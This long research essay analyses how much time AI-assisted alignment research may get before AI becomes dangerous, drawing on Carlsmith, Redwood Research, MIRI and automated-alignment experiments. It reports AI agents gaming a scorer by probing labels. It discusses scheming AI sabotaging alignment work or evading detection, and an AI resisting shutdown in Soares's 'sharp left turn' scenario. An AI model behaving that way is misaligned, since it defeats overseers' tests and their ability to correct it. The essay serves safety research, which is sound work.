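AI may gain the skills that speed up capabilities research before it becomes much use to alignment researchers. AI progress may then already be fast by the time AI can help them much, so the same distance between the thresholds would take less time to cross, whether software or hardware drives the progress.

### What a lag does to the window

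Suppose the thresholds are three year-equivalents apart, and AI progress becomes four times as fast once AI can do most capabilities research. If AI reaches the opening threshold one year-equivalent before this speed-up, it covers the first year-equivalent in 12 months and the other two in six, so the window lasts 18 months. If it reaches that threshold after the speed-up, it covers all three in nine months.

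The second case is too optimistic, because the closing threshold stays the same when alignment skills come late. Suppose that in the first case AI has to become one year-equivalent more capable before it can greatly help with alignment. It reaches the opening threshold just as the speed-up begins, with two year-equivalents left, so the window shrinks from 18 months to six. A further lag of half a year-equivalent cuts it to 4.5 months, below Cotra's minimum of six months to a year. Most of the loss comes from the first year-equivalent of lag, because progress is still slow then.

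Some of this loss may already have happened at Anthropic, if its alignment research has not sped up as much as its overall progress.

### Why capabilities research may speed up first

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls this problem "uneven capability arrival" and counts it among the practical obstacles that worry him most. His essay on automating alignment research explains why it might happen by sorting research according to how people check it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a metric has improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data and correctly predicts new results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can do little except think about it, and humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way. Capabilities research has many metrics, while much alignment research resembles normal science and some of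 it is conceptual.

A researcher who wants a model to write better code can train it, count the tests its code passes, and try again, but no one can test whether a model would seize power by giving it a real chance to do so. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or weaker models with deliberate flaws. They then have to judge what the results imply about a more capable system. Later work exposes bad judgements in most sciences, but a bad judgement in alignment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake.

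This also makes it harder to train AI to do alignment research. If people rate an AI's research and their ratings are flawed, training rewards work that looks right to them, and the remaining errors tend to be the ones they are least likely to notice. Running many studies may not help much, because copies of one model can share the same blind spots. A reviewer who treats their results as independent will become too confident. Alignment research could therefore appear to speed up greatly while much of the extra output is wrong, and a company might wrongly believe it had reached the opening threshold.

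Alignment researchers may also have to wait longer for results than capabilities researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, warn that some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capability. A misaligned AI could widen the gap by doing good capabilities research while sabotaging alignment research or withholding its best alignment ideas. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it does not yet know how to safely reach aligned, fully self-improving AI.

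Cotra described an extreme version of the lag in her 80,000 Hours interview. AI systems might become extraordinarily good at AI research and nothing else, not even safety research that closely resembles it. Their only skill might be making future systems learn from less data. A company might then know for six months or a year that an intelligence explosion was under way, but have no AI that could help it prepare. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system could not take over. Cotra agreed that the danger would come later, if the narrow systems found a training method that quickly produced a general superintelligence. In that case, AI would cross the window's opening and closing thresholds at almost the same time, after a long and visible period of acceleration.

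### Why alignment research may keep up

Cotra also gave reasons to doubt that the lag will be so severe. Much safety research is ordinary machine learning work, so AI already helps with it, and her friends who get big speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. She expects AI to be less useful for tasks further from machine learning and software engineering, so moral philosophy or policy design would lag more than work on alignment and control.

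People could also use AI systems that are good at AI research to train the skills those systems lack. A model that is poor at planning alignment studies, for example, could still help collect examples, design a training method and test the result. But if progress is four times as fast as before, AI moves as far toward the closing threshold during three months of such training as it once did in a year. The training also requires a way to tell good plans from bad ones, which conceptual research lacks.

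To address this problem, Carlsmith suggests that companies first automate empirical alignment research, where experiments can show whether an idea works, and then use a huge amount of that automated labour to improve methods for checking the rest. Automated researchers could, for instance, study whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't. Carlsmith adds that hard-to-check work is a problem in many other fields, including parts of capabilities research, so companies have commercial reasons to solve it. But they might solve it too late in an intelligence explosion to leave enough time for alignment.

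### A forecast for ten research areas

A 2026 forecast estimated which areas of AI research would be the first to become ten times as fast. Its author chose five safety areas and five capabilities areas and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means that AI should speed the area up sooner. The scores combine the author's judgements with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The table gives each factor's weight and the average score for each group of areas.

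| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, available feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

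The weighted averages came to 5.21 for safety research and 6.45 for capabilities research.

| Safety area | Score | Capabilities area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and running models | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Data generation | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Post-training | 6.21 |
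| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |

Four of the five capabilities areas scored higher than every safety area. Pre-training was the exception, because its experiments need so much computing power. Alignment theory, which depends on insight and is very hard to check, came last.

The two factors with the most weight almost cancel out, because capabilities research has much clearer feedback but a shortage of chips slows it more than alignment research. Most of the final gap therefore comes from the factors with less weight, especially the need for insight, the risk of sabotage and commercial incentives. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the gap from 1.24 points to about 0.14, so the forecast depends heavily on how well labour can replace chips in AI research. If it replaces them poorly, extra AI labour could help alignment researchers sooner than capabilities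 researchers.

One commenter objected that the forecast weighted sabotage too heavily, since the first AI systems able to automate research may not be scheming. The author had already halved the factor's weight for this reason, and replied that removing it would not change the conclusion. The averages support this, since the gap between them would still be about 0.94 points.

The same commenter made a better objection about feedback. Once an AI can reliably do tasks that take a week, researchers need even longer tasks to measure further improvement, so each test takes longer. Capabilities researchers will then have to speed up their tests or find quicker substitutes. Safety researchers already rely on substitutes, many of them quick, because they can't let an AI gain enough power to take over just to see what it does. If this is right, capabilities research will lose some of its biggest advantage,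 better feedback, as AI improves. The argument doesn't apply to research that makes models more efficient without changing their ability, and pre-training researchers already have a good, quick measure in how well a model predicts text.

Another commenter proposed an eighth factor, whether an area benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. Many mediocre ideas for pre-training are of little use, but many examples of an AI planting a back door in code can help control research, even if the back doors would fool only amateurs. The author agreed that this factor would favour control research and tests for dangerous capabilities.

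The author spent about a week on the forecast and called the results highly uncertain. The scores give only an order, so we can't use them to tell whether the lag will be three weeks or three years. They also leave out partial automation by AI, which already speeds up both kinds of research.

### Experiments with AI alignment researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic experiment published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small language model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn the task from those labels. A score of 0 means the larger model does no better than the small one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

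Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test, so results on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline there. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems and found no statistically significant improvement. Wen and colleagues tried only that one method and suspect that they applied it poorly.

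The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but their fixes led the agents to find new tricks.

In Anthropic's later experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour, 28 safety researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten. Chen and colleagues found that the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. This comparison is again biased towards the agents, partly because their result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. In a more informative test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Experienced researchers may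 therefore no longer be needed to choose the approach for problems with good benchmarks. But the agents could try hundreds of methods because each attempt took only about half an hour of training on one chip, which would not be possible for a failure that takes days to appear.

Results were more mixed in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on searching about 131,000 features, or patterns of internal activity, in Google's Gemma 2 model. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese or tax filing, an agent had to write test sentences, compare how strongly features responded, and choose the feature that matched best.

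| Test of the chosen feature | Best agent | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the concept and not to similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steers the model's writing towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were good at finding features that correlated with a concept, but much worse at finding ones that could make the model write about it. They also often misread their own measurements. Some of the expert features came from public presets for steering, which may explain part of that gap. Still, models with higher general capability usually did better (rank correlation 0.8). This is some evidence that this alignment skill improves with general capability, but it doesn't show whether the skill arrives as early as skill at capabilities research.

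Running more agents may help less than hoped, because they tend to produce the same ideas. In the experiment on misbehaviour, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique. The agents in the April experiment also settled on a few ideas unless each received a different starting point. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes independent reruns that ended up with the same strategies and failures. If ten runs reach the same result because of a shared mistake, their agreement is poor evidence that a safety method works.

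These experiments test only the measurable part of alignment research. Suppose this part is half of the work and AI does it instantly. By Amdahl's law, alignment research overall becomes only twice as fast. If four-fifths of capabilities research is measurable, the same AI makes it five times as fast, provided there are enough chips. These shares are invented, but they show how alignment research could lag behind capabilities research even if AI were equally good at measurable tasks in both fields.

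People can reduce the lag by making more alignment problems measurable, and they can start before AI can solve those problems. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied AI agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a crucial role, particularly in coming up with the ideas. It also found that current agents are not good enough at pinpointing hacks, so people cannot yet rely on AI to check whether a high score is genuine.

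## How much alignment research fits into the window

AI labour shortens the window by speeding up capabilities research, but it can also do alignment research. The number of months between the thresholds is therefore a poor guide to how much alignment research people and AI systems can finish in that time.

### Why a short window can hold a lot of research

In Davidson and Houlden's model, full automation multiplies research labour by 900 and makes software progress about eight times as fast. AI then advances three year-equivalents in about nine months. At its old pace, software progress alone would have taken 72 months. If alignment research gets the same share of labour in both cases, about 112 times as much alignment labour goes into the nine months as would have gone into the 72.

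Research progress grows more slowly than research labour, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips. Suppose these problems hold back alignment research exactly as much as capabilities research. Alignment research then also becomes eight times as fast, so a window shortened from 72 months to nine allows the same amount of alignment progress.

A window can also be short because the next gains in capability are easy to find. If they take half as much labour as expected, the window lasts about half as long. The labour available each month stays the same, so alignment research gets only about half as much in total. A six-month window may therefore be much safer if it is short because labour is plentiful than if it is short because capability gains were easy to find.

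### Eight years of work in two months

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, put numbers on this in an online exchange with a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Greenblatt imagined a company whose AI systems are better than top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy. In this scenario, the systems are also almost perfectly aligned and try hard even on work nobody can check, and the company spends 20% of its resources on alignment and 80% on capabilities.

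Greenblatt guessed that the systems would do about 3 million years of human work per calendar year, with each copy working at 50 times human speed. That implies 60,000 copies, of which 12,000 work on alignment. In two months each copy does a little over eight years of work, so the company gets roughly what 10,000 top experts would produce in eight years. In six months it gets what they would produce in 25 years.

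These figures assume that capability stays fixed. If the systems become as productive as copies running five times faster, they do more than 40 years of work in two months, provided that they are still aligned.

The size of the workforce is very uncertain, as Greenblatt says, but other estimates are not wildly different. Chan and colleagues' figure for OpenAI was the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. In 2023 a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy started from the world's stock of AI chips and concluded that each month of a company's lead could yield 15 months of work by 15,000 researchers. That is about 19,000 years of work per month, compared with 50,000 in Greenblatt's estimate. The 2023 estimate relies on a guess that 100 tokens of model output contribute as much to alignment as one second of a researcher's work, a number the researcher admitted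 they had more or less made up.

Greenblatt concluded that anyone who expects disaster from this starting point must think that takeoff is very fast, alignment is very hard, or alignment research badly lacks computing power. The MIRI member replied that Greenblatt was assuming most of what is in dispute. They thought it was a mistake to assume that methods that plausibly work on today's models will also work on useful autonomous researchers. They also found it unclear why the fears about superintelligence would not already apply to AI that can do open-ended, conceptual work. This is a fair objection to the calculation as a forecast, since Greenblatt himself put the chance that such systems would scheme by default, secretly working towards goals of their own, at around 40%. But the calculation does narrow the disagreement. If it is roughly right, people mainly have to align AI that is about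 as capable as humans, and can leave the harder problem to those systems.

### Twenty years of work in half a year

Greenblatt made a less generous estimate in the comments on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), a post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He assumed that alignment gets only 5% of the company's resources, and he included the period before people hand all safety work over to AI.

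Greenblatt supposed a handover in late 2030. In that scenario, safety research runs on average 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI in the year before AI outperforms the best human coders, and four times as fast in the year after. The last two years before the handover therefore contain as much research as 6.5 years without AI, which is useful but far less than is possible once people no longer have to stay involved.

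Greenblatt guessed that things go well after the handover if the AI systems do 20 serial years of work, with more than 100,000 copies working in parallel throughout, before capabilities advance too far. He了 defined "too far" as three standard deviations of human ability above the systems that took over. Serial years follow one another, so adding more copies can't shorten them. At 40 times human speed, 20 serial years take half a year.

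Greenblatt thought it about 65% likely that capabilities would advance that far within half a year. If the systems' productivity stayed constant, alignment research would therefore probably fall behind. But Greenblatt supposed that they would be three times as productive after one standard deviation and ten times after two, and concluded that alignment research would keep up if the whole advance took more than about 0.05 years, or 18 days.

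The 18-day figure is slightly too low on these assumptions. The 20 years of work take about three weeks if productivity rises smoothly, reaching 30 times its starting level by the end. They take 39 days if productivity rises in steps, staying at 1 times that level until the first standard deviation, at 3 times until the second and at 10 times until the third. The conclusion is the same either way, because few forecasters expect an advance of this size within weeks. Greenblatt put the chance of success after a good handover at about 80%, but called the model badly oversimplified.

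The two estimates also assume very different workforces. If 100,000 copies at 40 times human speed are 5% of the total, the whole workforce does 80 million years of work per year, nearly 27 times the 3 million in the other estimate. Even if 20% of the smaller workforce did alignment research, it would take more than three years to do the required 2 million years of work. But those 12,000 researchers would get through 20 years of serial work in less than five months. Nobody knows whether alignment needs long chains of reasoning or a great many researchers working at once, so it is unclear whether the smaller workforce would be enough.

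Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that Greenblatt had earlier mentioned a million AI systems spending 100 years each on the problem, which is 50 times as much work as his later figure. Based on a quick estimate, Habryka thought it very unlikely that a company could get that much work done without slowing down. Greenblatt replied that the larger figure was an example of an ample amount and the smaller one was closer to a best guess, but that a factor of 50 was within the margin of error. An error that large could easily determine whether the research fits into the window. At 40 times human speed, 100 serial years of work would take two and a half years.

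Greenblatt did not think a shortage of labour after the handover was the greatest danger. Given the effort companies are likely to make, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70% that they would fail to produce AI fit to take over safety work, but later called one of the inputs to this estimate too pessimistic.

### How much labour alignment needs compared with capabilities

Both estimates depend on how far a given amount of labour advances alignment compared with capabilities. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt and Julian Stastny call the ratio between the two needs the "deference-goodness tax". It is the research effort needed to keep AI of a given capability fit to run safety work, divided by the effort needed to reach that capability. Alignment keeps pace through a step in capability if

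$$\frac{s}{1-s} \geq \frac{E_{\text{align}}}{E_{\text{cap}}}$$

where $s$ is the share of research effort that goes to alignment, and $E_{\text{align}}$ and $E_{\text{cap}}$ are the amounts of effort that alignment and capabilities need for that step.

Calendar time does not appear in the condition. If a company doubles its research workforce and keeps the same share for alignment, alignment and capabilities research both speed up, and the condition is no easier or harder to meet. If capabilities research becomes easier while alignment stays as hard, the right-hand side rises and alignment can fall behind, even in a window of several years.

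If alignment and capabilities get equal shares of the labour, alignment has to advance at least as fast per unit of labour as capabilities do. With 20% of the labour, alignment has to advance four times as fast per unit, and with 5%, 19 times as fast. In the two-month estimate, alignment gets 100,000 years of work and capabilities get 400,000. If making each step in capability safe takes as much work as achieving it, alignment gets only a quarter of the work it needs.

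If researchers found an alignment method that kept working as AI became more capable, later steps would need little further alignment work. Greenblatt's 20 serial years are a guess at the work needed to develop such a method, which is why a 5% share can be enough in that estimate.

Redwood Research thinks the effort needed to stay safe could turn out to be negligible or ten times the effort needed to advance capabilities. In the second case, alignment would need 91% of all research effort, which few companies would accept without being forced to. Redwood expects the safety effort required to vary with capability and eventually become small, though the total before then could be substantial.

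Alignment research may depend more on thinking and less on computing power than capabilities research does, which is a reason for optimism. Suppose labour has a weight of 70% in alignment research and 50% in capabilities research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 in both. With Davidson and Houlden's discount for parallel work, 900 times the labour would make capabilities research about eight times as fast and alignment research about 17 times as fast, so the tax would fall by more than half. The weights are invented, but safety research is also less short of chips in the forecast of ten research areas.

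Greenblatt, of Redwood, thinks that if people hand over to AI that is already well aligned and competent, it has perhaps a 90% chance or better of managing the rest with about a month's lead over competitors. This estimate is a judgement, and it doesn't account for how hard it is to develop such AI.

### The objection that alignment has no loop of its own

The MIRI member saw no reason to expect AI to be as useful for safety as for capabilities, or to think that less safety work remains. They also denied that safety research has a feedback loop comparable to the one in capabilities research. Alignment research produces methods and evidence, which do not add to the supply of labour. On this view, further progress in capabilities will probably widen the gap between the two, and safety is most likely to catch up through some kind of pause.

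Redwood argues that each generation of AI can be aligned and wise enough to make its successor wiser and more aligned, much as each generation of capabilities researchers makes the next more capable. This alignment loop gets its extra labour from the capabilities loop, so it cannot accelerate by itself. It can still keep pace if alignment researchers can use every new model as soon as capabilities researchers do. It fails if the new model can be trusted to write training code but not to judge whether its successor is safe.

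Capabilities researchers can usually tell sooner than alignment researchers whether an idea works. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary from August 2026, warns that AI left to run AI research would focus by default on what it can measure. A bigger workforce could then produce a lot of research that does little for safety.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the discussion with Greenblatt that this disadvantage should shrink. Capabilities researchers can improve the models they have, while alignment researchers are mostly waiting for the models they worry about. Those models will be much closer to existing once AI is good enough to take over safety work. Capabilities research at that level will also involve judgements that are hard to check, so companies will need to get AIs to make an honest effort on such tasks anyway.

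Greenblatt replied that feedback on scheming will stay worse, because a scheming AI tries to avoid detection. An AI that studies whether a much more capable successor is scheming has an opponent, unlike one that studies training efficiency. Shah agreed that this applies to research on the causes of scheming, but much other work doesn't need real schemers. Researchers can study oversight with ordinary models and test control measures against models they have trained or instructed to behave badly. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, added that it is unclear whether such progress would reduce the risk from real schemers.

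They also disagreed about what happens when large groups of AI systems work together for a long time. Greenblatt worried that a group could drift into bad ideas that ruin its alignment research while its capabilities research carries on. Shah saw no reason why the opposite should be less likely. Greenblatt answered that symmetry would not remove the risk. If alignment research alone goes wrong in 10% of cases, and capabilities research alone in another 10%, the extra time people may gain in the second set of cases doesn't help them in the first. Shah's better point was that the two kinds of research are similar enough that either both would go wrong or neither would, which would make 10% too high.

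None of them had data on this. The experiments with AI alignment researchers measure success on particular problems. Estimating the tax would also require the same measurement for capabilities research, with equal labour.

### What does not speed up

So far every part of alignment research has been able to use more labour, but some steps take about the same time no matter how many AI systems a company has. People have to notice that the window has opened, move staff and chips to alignment, and understand enough of the results to act on them. Some experiments also take a fixed time.

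Suppose these steps take three months in total and no useful alignment work happens in the meantime. The table compares this case with one in which a company has prepared well enough to lose only one month.

| Length of the window | Time left after a three-month delay | Time left after a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months (75%) | 11 months (92%) |
| 6 months | 3 months (50%) | 5 months (83%) |
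| 4 months | 1 month (25%) | 3 months (75%) |
| 3 months | None | 2 months (67%) |

A three-month delay takes up a quarter of a 12-month window and three-quarters of a four-month one. In the shortest windows, extra labour cannot make up for the delay because no months are left for research. Preparation also helps most when the window is short. It triples the usable time in a four-month window, from one month to three, but adds less than a quarter in a 12-month window.

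A three-month delay is realistic, since almost that long passed between Anthropic's August report and its November filing. A company that recognises AI progress has sped up must still decide what to do. Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research lists practical failures that could waste an AI that is good at alignment research, including too little computing power, too few staff and too little attention from the company's leaders. He offers no clever remedy and says people simply have to make the investment. Companies can do some of this in advance, for example by reserving chips for alignment research and agreeing which measurement will trigger their response.

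Human checking may be the hardest delay to shorten. Redwood expects people to need at least a few months to work out how to hand over safely, and says this makes the AI's speed much less important. Suppose people need three months and the AI then has to do five years of work. At 20 times human speed, the total is six months. At 500 times, it is a little over three months, so making the AI 25 times faster cuts the total by slightly less than half.

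*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, applies the same reasoning to capability. If people have to understand each result before the AI can build on it, a smarter AI has to wait for them just as a weaker one does. Using a more capable system would therefore expose the company to more danger without producing much more research.

The more work there is to do, the tighter this limit is. Another summary of Greenblatt's arguments describes a scenario with a three-month lead and 25 to 125 years of intellectual work, which would have to be done 100 to 500 times faster than normal. Its guess is that people with AI assistance might be able to check work done at ten times the normal speed, but not at 100 times. The summary notes that the range of 100 to 500 has no firm basis, and that people might be able to stay in charge throughout if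 a tenfold speed-up were enough.

Carlsmith describes letting AI systems keep working while people review the results and step in only when they find a problem, so that review doesn't delay the research. This works well when people can undo the consequences, as with a flawed experiment, but badly when a company has already used the flawed result to train its next model. At 50 times human speed, the AI systems would do almost two years' worth of human work during a two-week review.

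Some tests of AI behaviour also have to run for a long time. If AI takes over safety work, Redwood wants it to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of labour, as it learns about its situation and passes ideas between copies. At 50 times human speed, a test that covers a decade of work takes more than ten weeks, and running more copies does not shorten it. But Redwood guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting AI to stay aligned and useful for about a month of work, and a test of that length would take 15 hours. If the guess is right, long tests matter much less than human understanding.

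### Most of the labour arrives at the end

The last weeks of a fast takeoff contain far more labour than the first, but the table of delays weights every month equally. In Davidson and Houlden's model, labour doubles each time software does. With $r$ held at 1.2, AI advances three year-equivalents in 24 doublings, which take about six months. If alignment gets a fixed share of the labour throughout, nearly half of all alignment labour occurs during the final doubling, which lasts five days, and about 97% occurs in the final month.

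Because extra labour has diminishing returns, the research is spread more evenly over the window than the labour is. If alignment research responds to extra labour as capabilities research does in the model, about 60% of the research happens in the final month and only about 6% in the first three months.

A late start therefore loses less research than the length of the delay suggests, while a lag between finishing research and using it loses much more. If people need a month to understand a result and build it into the next model, everything from the final month comes too late, and that month contains most of the alignment research in the window. Early work also matters more than its share of the total, because it produces the tests and methods that people need before they can trust later systems to do alignment research.

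By the same arithmetic, a one-month pause in capability improvements just before the closing threshold would roughly double the alignment research done in the whole window, if the company kept the same share of labour on alignment. People would also have time to absorb the results. Greenblatt's two-month calculation holds capability fixed, so it describes such a pause better than a race.

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap recommends something similar for a responsible company that leads its competitors by one to 12 months. The company keeps developing its AI until it is just capable enough to take over safety work, then pauses and spends most of its lead making that AI trustworthy. It saves the rest so that the AI has time to align its own successors before competitors catch up.

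Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to increase capabilities too quickly and then hand over too late, as people gradually lose track of what their AI systems are doing. They say that even if a company follows the plan, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. The plan is for companies with little time, and both it and Carlsmith's essay treat more time as better.

### Whether slow takeoff goes with hard alignment

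A slow takeoff leaves more months for research, which makes it look safer, but Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, pointed out that it may also be a sign that alignment is hard. If AI labour adds little to capabilities research, it may add little to alignment research for the same reasons, such as small experiments not carrying over to large models or theory being a poor guide to what works. Fast takeoff would then tend to go with easy alignment, since both follow from high returns to research labour.

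Greenblatt mostly agreed but gave a reason for the opposite pattern. Intelligence might have a small, simple core that AI could discover largely by reasoning. If so, capabilities would advance very quickly and alignment would be harder. Lifland's argument is probably stronger for alignment research that resembles ordinary machine learning, because the two fields share many methods. It applies less to conceptual questions that experiments cannot settle.

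An example shows how much the pattern matters. Suppose the window is equally likely to last four or 12 months, and alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. In the middle column, easy alignment takes three months of work and hard alignment takes nine. In the right-hand column, they take six and 18 months. People succeed if the work fits into the window.

| How takeoff speed and difficulty are related | Chance of success if alignment takes 3 or 9 months | Chance of success if alignment takes 6 or 18 months |
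|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 75% | 25% |
| Slow takeoff goes with hard alignment | 100% | 0% |
| Fast takeoff goes with hard alignment | 50% | 50% |

If slow takeoff tends to coincide with hard alignment, longer windows also have more work to fit in. The outcome then depends less on takeoff speed and more on whether alignment is generally easy enough, which raises an optimist's estimate of success and lowers a pessimist's. Lifland made this point about Greenblatt's 80% estimate, which treats takeoff speed as uncertain but the amount of alignment work as fixed. Since that estimate is optimistic, it could rise if the amount of work were also treated as uncertain and correlated with the length of the window.

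If fast takeoff instead tends to coincide with hard alignment, the worst combination, a four-month window and nine or 18 months of work, becomes common. A forecaster who expects a short window should then be more worried than the window's length alone would suggest.

Fixed delays make Lifland's argument less reassuring, because they do not shrink when alignment is easy. With a three-month delay, the easy case in the middle column needs six months in total and no longer fits into the four-month window of a fast takeoff. The hard case needs 12 months and only just fits into its 12-month window. The chance of success falls from 100% to 50%, and all of the loss comes from the fast takeoff.

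## The claim that sharp capability gains leave no safe window

Some researchers, many of them at MIRI, think people will never get much safe alignment help from AI, because AI will become dangerous too early or too suddenly. If they are right, there is no usable window whose length could be estimated from takeoff speed.

### Two claims with different remedies

Carlsmith distinguishes two worries that people often conflate. One is that no safe level of capability exists, because any AI able to greatly speed up alignment research could also disempower humanity. The other is that a safe level exists, but AI passes through it too fast for anyone to use it.

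If the thresholds are three years of progress apart at the old pace, and AI crosses the gap 100 times faster, the window lasts 11 days. If governments could hold AI progress to the old pace, it would last three years. A speed limit is therefore a good remedy if AI would otherwise cross the gap too fast.

Suppose AI reaches the closing threshold one year-equivalent before the opening one. At four times the old pace, people spend three months with AI that could disempower them but cannot yet greatly help with alignment. Slowing to the old pace stretches those three months to a year. In this case, a slowdown helps only if it comes before AI reaches the closing threshold, when people can use the extra time to solve alignment themselves or to build countermeasures that raise the closing threshold above the opening one.

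Evidence on takeoff speed can therefore strengthen or weaken the claim that progress will be too fast, but it cannot settle whether a safe level of capability exists. To test that, researchers have to compare how much a model helps with alignment and how well the same model could attack. Gradual progress helps mainly by giving them more models to compare.

The closing threshold depends on countermeasures, so the no-safe-level claim also has to hold for every defence that people could realistically build. Showing that AI at the opening threshold could take over a world as poorly defended as today's does not establish the claim.

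### The argument in seven steps

Most of the argument is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nate Soares, now its president, named its central event in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) and the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restate it for a wider audience. Put together, it runs as follows:

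1. AI progress does not stop at human level, and AI may pass that level quickly.
2. An AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to end the danger.
3. The general skill that makes an AI useful also makes it dangerous.
4. At some point, AI's general ability rises sharply and reaches far beyond anything in its training.
5. Its alignment does not carry over to the new situations.
6. The worst failures first appear at dangerous levels, where a single one can be fatal.
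7. People therefore have to solve alignment before they can trust AI to help with it.

Soares calls the combination of rising ability and failing alignment the "sharp left turn". He imagines a company that trains an AI to pursue goals stated in English, to let operators remove it from games, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities become truly general. The training that made its beliefs accurate keeps working, but the training that made it accept shutdown fails, because being shut down would interfere with almost any goal.

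The sharp left turn does not require AI to improve itself. Soares points out that humans are far more capable than other animals even though they cannot redesign their own brains. So no model of the software feedback loop, however good, can rule it out.

Alignment's failure to carry over is a separate problem from the length of the window. Researchers could have ten years with safe and useful AI and still learn little that holds for AI beyond the closing threshold. *AGI Ruin* still treats alignment as possible. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He sees the difficulty as having to succeed on the first attempt that matters, within a time limit.

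### How quickly AI passes human level

MIRI's favourite example is the board game Go. *The Problem* says that within a year, AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one. One system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of strategy and far surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI expects something similar in science and engineering, partly because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire.

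Go is unusual in that its rules determine the winner of every game without error, so an AI can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), notes that programs can check mathematical proofs in a similar way, but that nothing comparable exists for military strategy, running a business or making AI safe. Even perfect feedback doesn't guarantee a sudden jump in capability, since chess has it too and chess programs improved roughly linearly in Elo.

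AI research has so far sped up without a leap like AlphaGo Zero's. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and the largest recent surprise, Claude Mythos Preview, was about five months ahead of the earlier trend. A single jump of three years' worth of progress would be about seven times as large. This is evidence against the claim that gains will come too fast, but it isn't strong, because Soares expects the sharp gains only once AI passes some level of generality, and progress could look smooth until then.

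### Whether safe AI is too weak to matter

Yudkowsky thinks weak AI cannot help because developers are competing. In *AGI Ruin* he estimates that two years after the first developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. The first developer must therefore use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else. He illustrates the power this takes with the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, though he does not advocate it. An AI that could do that could also kill everyone. People could not make the plan safe by checking it, because if they fully understood its effects, they could probably have made the plan themselves.

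Carlsmith replies that no single act has to be pivotal. Many people and AI systems could each make modest improvements to cybersecurity, monitoring, alignment methods and international agreements. Yudkowsky answers that none of this stops a careless rival six months later. His objection is a serious problem for any plan that relies on one cautious company, but it concerns what people do with AI's help and does not show that only a dangerous AI can provide that help. The opening threshold requires AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, which takes far less capability than destroying every GPU.

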